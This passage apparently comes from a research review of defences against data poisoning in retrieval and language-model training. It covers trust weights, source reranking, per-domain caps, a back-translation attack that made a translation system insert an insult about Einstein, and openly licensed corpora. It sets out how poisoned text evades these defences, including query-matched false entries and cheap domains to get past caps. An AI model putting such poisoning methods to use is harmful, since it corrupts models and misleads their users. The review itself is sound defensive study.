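The original weight made no significant difference. The higher weight helped, but the rise to 70.0% overstates its value, because none of the honest untrusted entries contained an answer, so excluding them only removed distractions. When the answers were in untrusted entries, the system never retrieved them, though the model said that it did not know in 96.2% of its responses.

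Karunanidhi describes the higher weight as completely excluding untrusted text. It did remove the honest entries from the retrieved text in the first of the harder cases. But in the main test, false entries still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text at the same weight, because their wording closely matched the questions. The weight was therefore harsher on honest writers, who had not tailored their text to the ranking.

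Karunanidhi concludes that no weight of this kind works well here, and suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources. Nobody has tested such a limit in Aegis. The attack was also simple, with no attempt to refine the false entries, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### Trust scores in document search

The problem remains when a system multiplies by a trust score instead of adding one. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) searched 120 health documents, 10 of them deliberately misleading. They multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a trust score for its source type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

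Across ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The number of misleading documents among the 50 results fell only from 16 to 14. It fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. In those two, the scores may have pushed down honest blogs and user posts, and misleading documents took their places.

With so few queries, the difference between 16 and 14 could be due to chance. The test also favoured the defence, because every misleading document was correctly labelled as a user post or AI-generated text. Such documents were harder to suppress when the researchers labelled them as coming from more reputable sources.

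### What carries over to training

In a search, documents compete for a few places, so a low score can push a poisoned page out completely. Pages do not compete this way in training, so a page with a low weight still affects the model a little, and the effects of many such pages add up. Training also does not use similarity to a particular question, so the weights and margins from these studies do not apply.

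Karunanidhi's harder cases suggest how to test a training weight fairly. If the only low-trust pages in an experiment are poisoned, any low weight will look good. A fair test would also include unpoisoned low-trust pages, some with facts found nowhere else, and would measure both whether the attack works and what knowledge the model loses.

The proposed limit on untrusted text would need to change for training. A 20% cap allows at most three of the 15 entries that Aegis retrieves, which leaves little room for poison. But 20% of a trillion-token corpus is 200 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents would easily fit. A cap per domain would be more useful. If a developer accepted at most 10 pages from each unrated domain, an attacker would need 25 domains to place 250 pages, which would cost about $250 at $10 a domain. This cap would also exclude most pages from a large honest site that nobody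 had rated.

### The nearest training experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that pretrains a language model with source trust weights while an attacker poisons the data. Hu and colleagues mention giving anonymous web text less weight as a possible defence, but do not test it. They doubt that filtering would be enough, because it would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. Their most effective poisoned documents were also ordinary prose, such as a software change note that presented the malicious command as a routine step.

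The nearest published test involves machine translation. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked a German-to-English system trained on trusted pairs of German sentences and their English translations, and on untrusted English text that came without translations. A second system translated the untrusted text into German to create more pairs, a method called back-translation.

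The attacker added 1,024 English sentences that called Albert Einstein "dopey", choosing ones whose back-translations tended to omit the insult. The new pairs therefore taught the system to add "dopey" when translating neutral German sentences about Einstein.

As a defence, the team repeated the trusted pairs more often during training. On the smaller dataset, with 200,000 trusted pairs, enough repetition gave partial protection but lowered translation quality by more than 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with reference translations. The team attributes most of this loss to a mismatch in subject matter, because the trusted pairs came from talks and the test from news. On the larger dataset, with 5 million trusted pairs, the attack still succeeded 43% of the time with the trusted pairs repeated eight times.

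This is evidence that extra weight on trusted data can fail even when that data contains no poison. But translation systems from 2021 are very different from current language models, and the attack exploited a weakness of back-translation. The experiment also changed the balance between only two datasets, whereas a developer training a model on web text would have to weight millions of individual sites.

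### Corpora built from approved sources

Some developers avoid the open web almost completely, though usually for copyright reasons. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from public-domain and openly licensed text, and compared it with similar collections. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a German corpus from non-web sources, and *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a small corpus in Brazilian Portuguese.

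| Corpus | Size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | Research papers, code, books, government records, wikis and forums from 30 sources |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Openly licensed text in many languages |
| KL3M | 3 terabytes, 1.35 trillion tokens | Almost entirely government documents |
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 terabytes, 228 billion tokens | English text from 12 sources |
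| German Commons | 154 billion tokens | Openly licensed German text |
| Manacá-1B | 20.1 billion tokens | 73% general web text, 24% legal documents, 3% Wikipedia |

An open licence does not mean that anyone has checked the text. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange answers, GitHub comments, about 330,000 wikis from outside the Wikimedia Foundation, and a recipe site with readers' comments appended to the articles. A stranger could add text to many of these sources without invalidating the licence. Nearly three-quarters of the "openly licensed" text for Manacá-1B comes from an existing web corpus.

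The web part of the Common Pile shows how much work an approved list requires. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with an open licence. They then manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept 537. The rejected domains included sites where the licence covered only an image or part of the text. The review established who had granted permission but did not assess whether the text was honest, and it would have to be repeated as sites changed owners.

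Models trained on such text can perform well. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. The first beat models with similar training budgets, such as the original Llama 7B, on more than half of the benchmarks, and the second was competitive with Llama 2 7B. Both scored below Qwen3 8B on most benchmarks, but Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The second Comma model already had to repeat some sources 16 times, so a developer could not reach 36 trillion tokens with this collection alone.

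The team also ran a smaller experiment to separate the effect of source choice from the amount of training, using otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on FineWeb, which comes from the open web, did best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model did best on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge but significantly worse on several commonsense tests. One of those tests depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which openly licensed sources cover poorly. Choosing only central websites lowered scores less in the WebGraphMix experiments, by about half a point on average for the larger models.

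KL3M is probably the hardest of these corpora to poison, since an outsider cannot easily add text to government records. But the Common Pile model outperformed the KL3M model on every benchmark, so a developer who chose KL3M for its security would give up some performance. A compromise would be to use the Common Pile without its wikis, forums and comments, but Kandpal and colleagues did not test that version.
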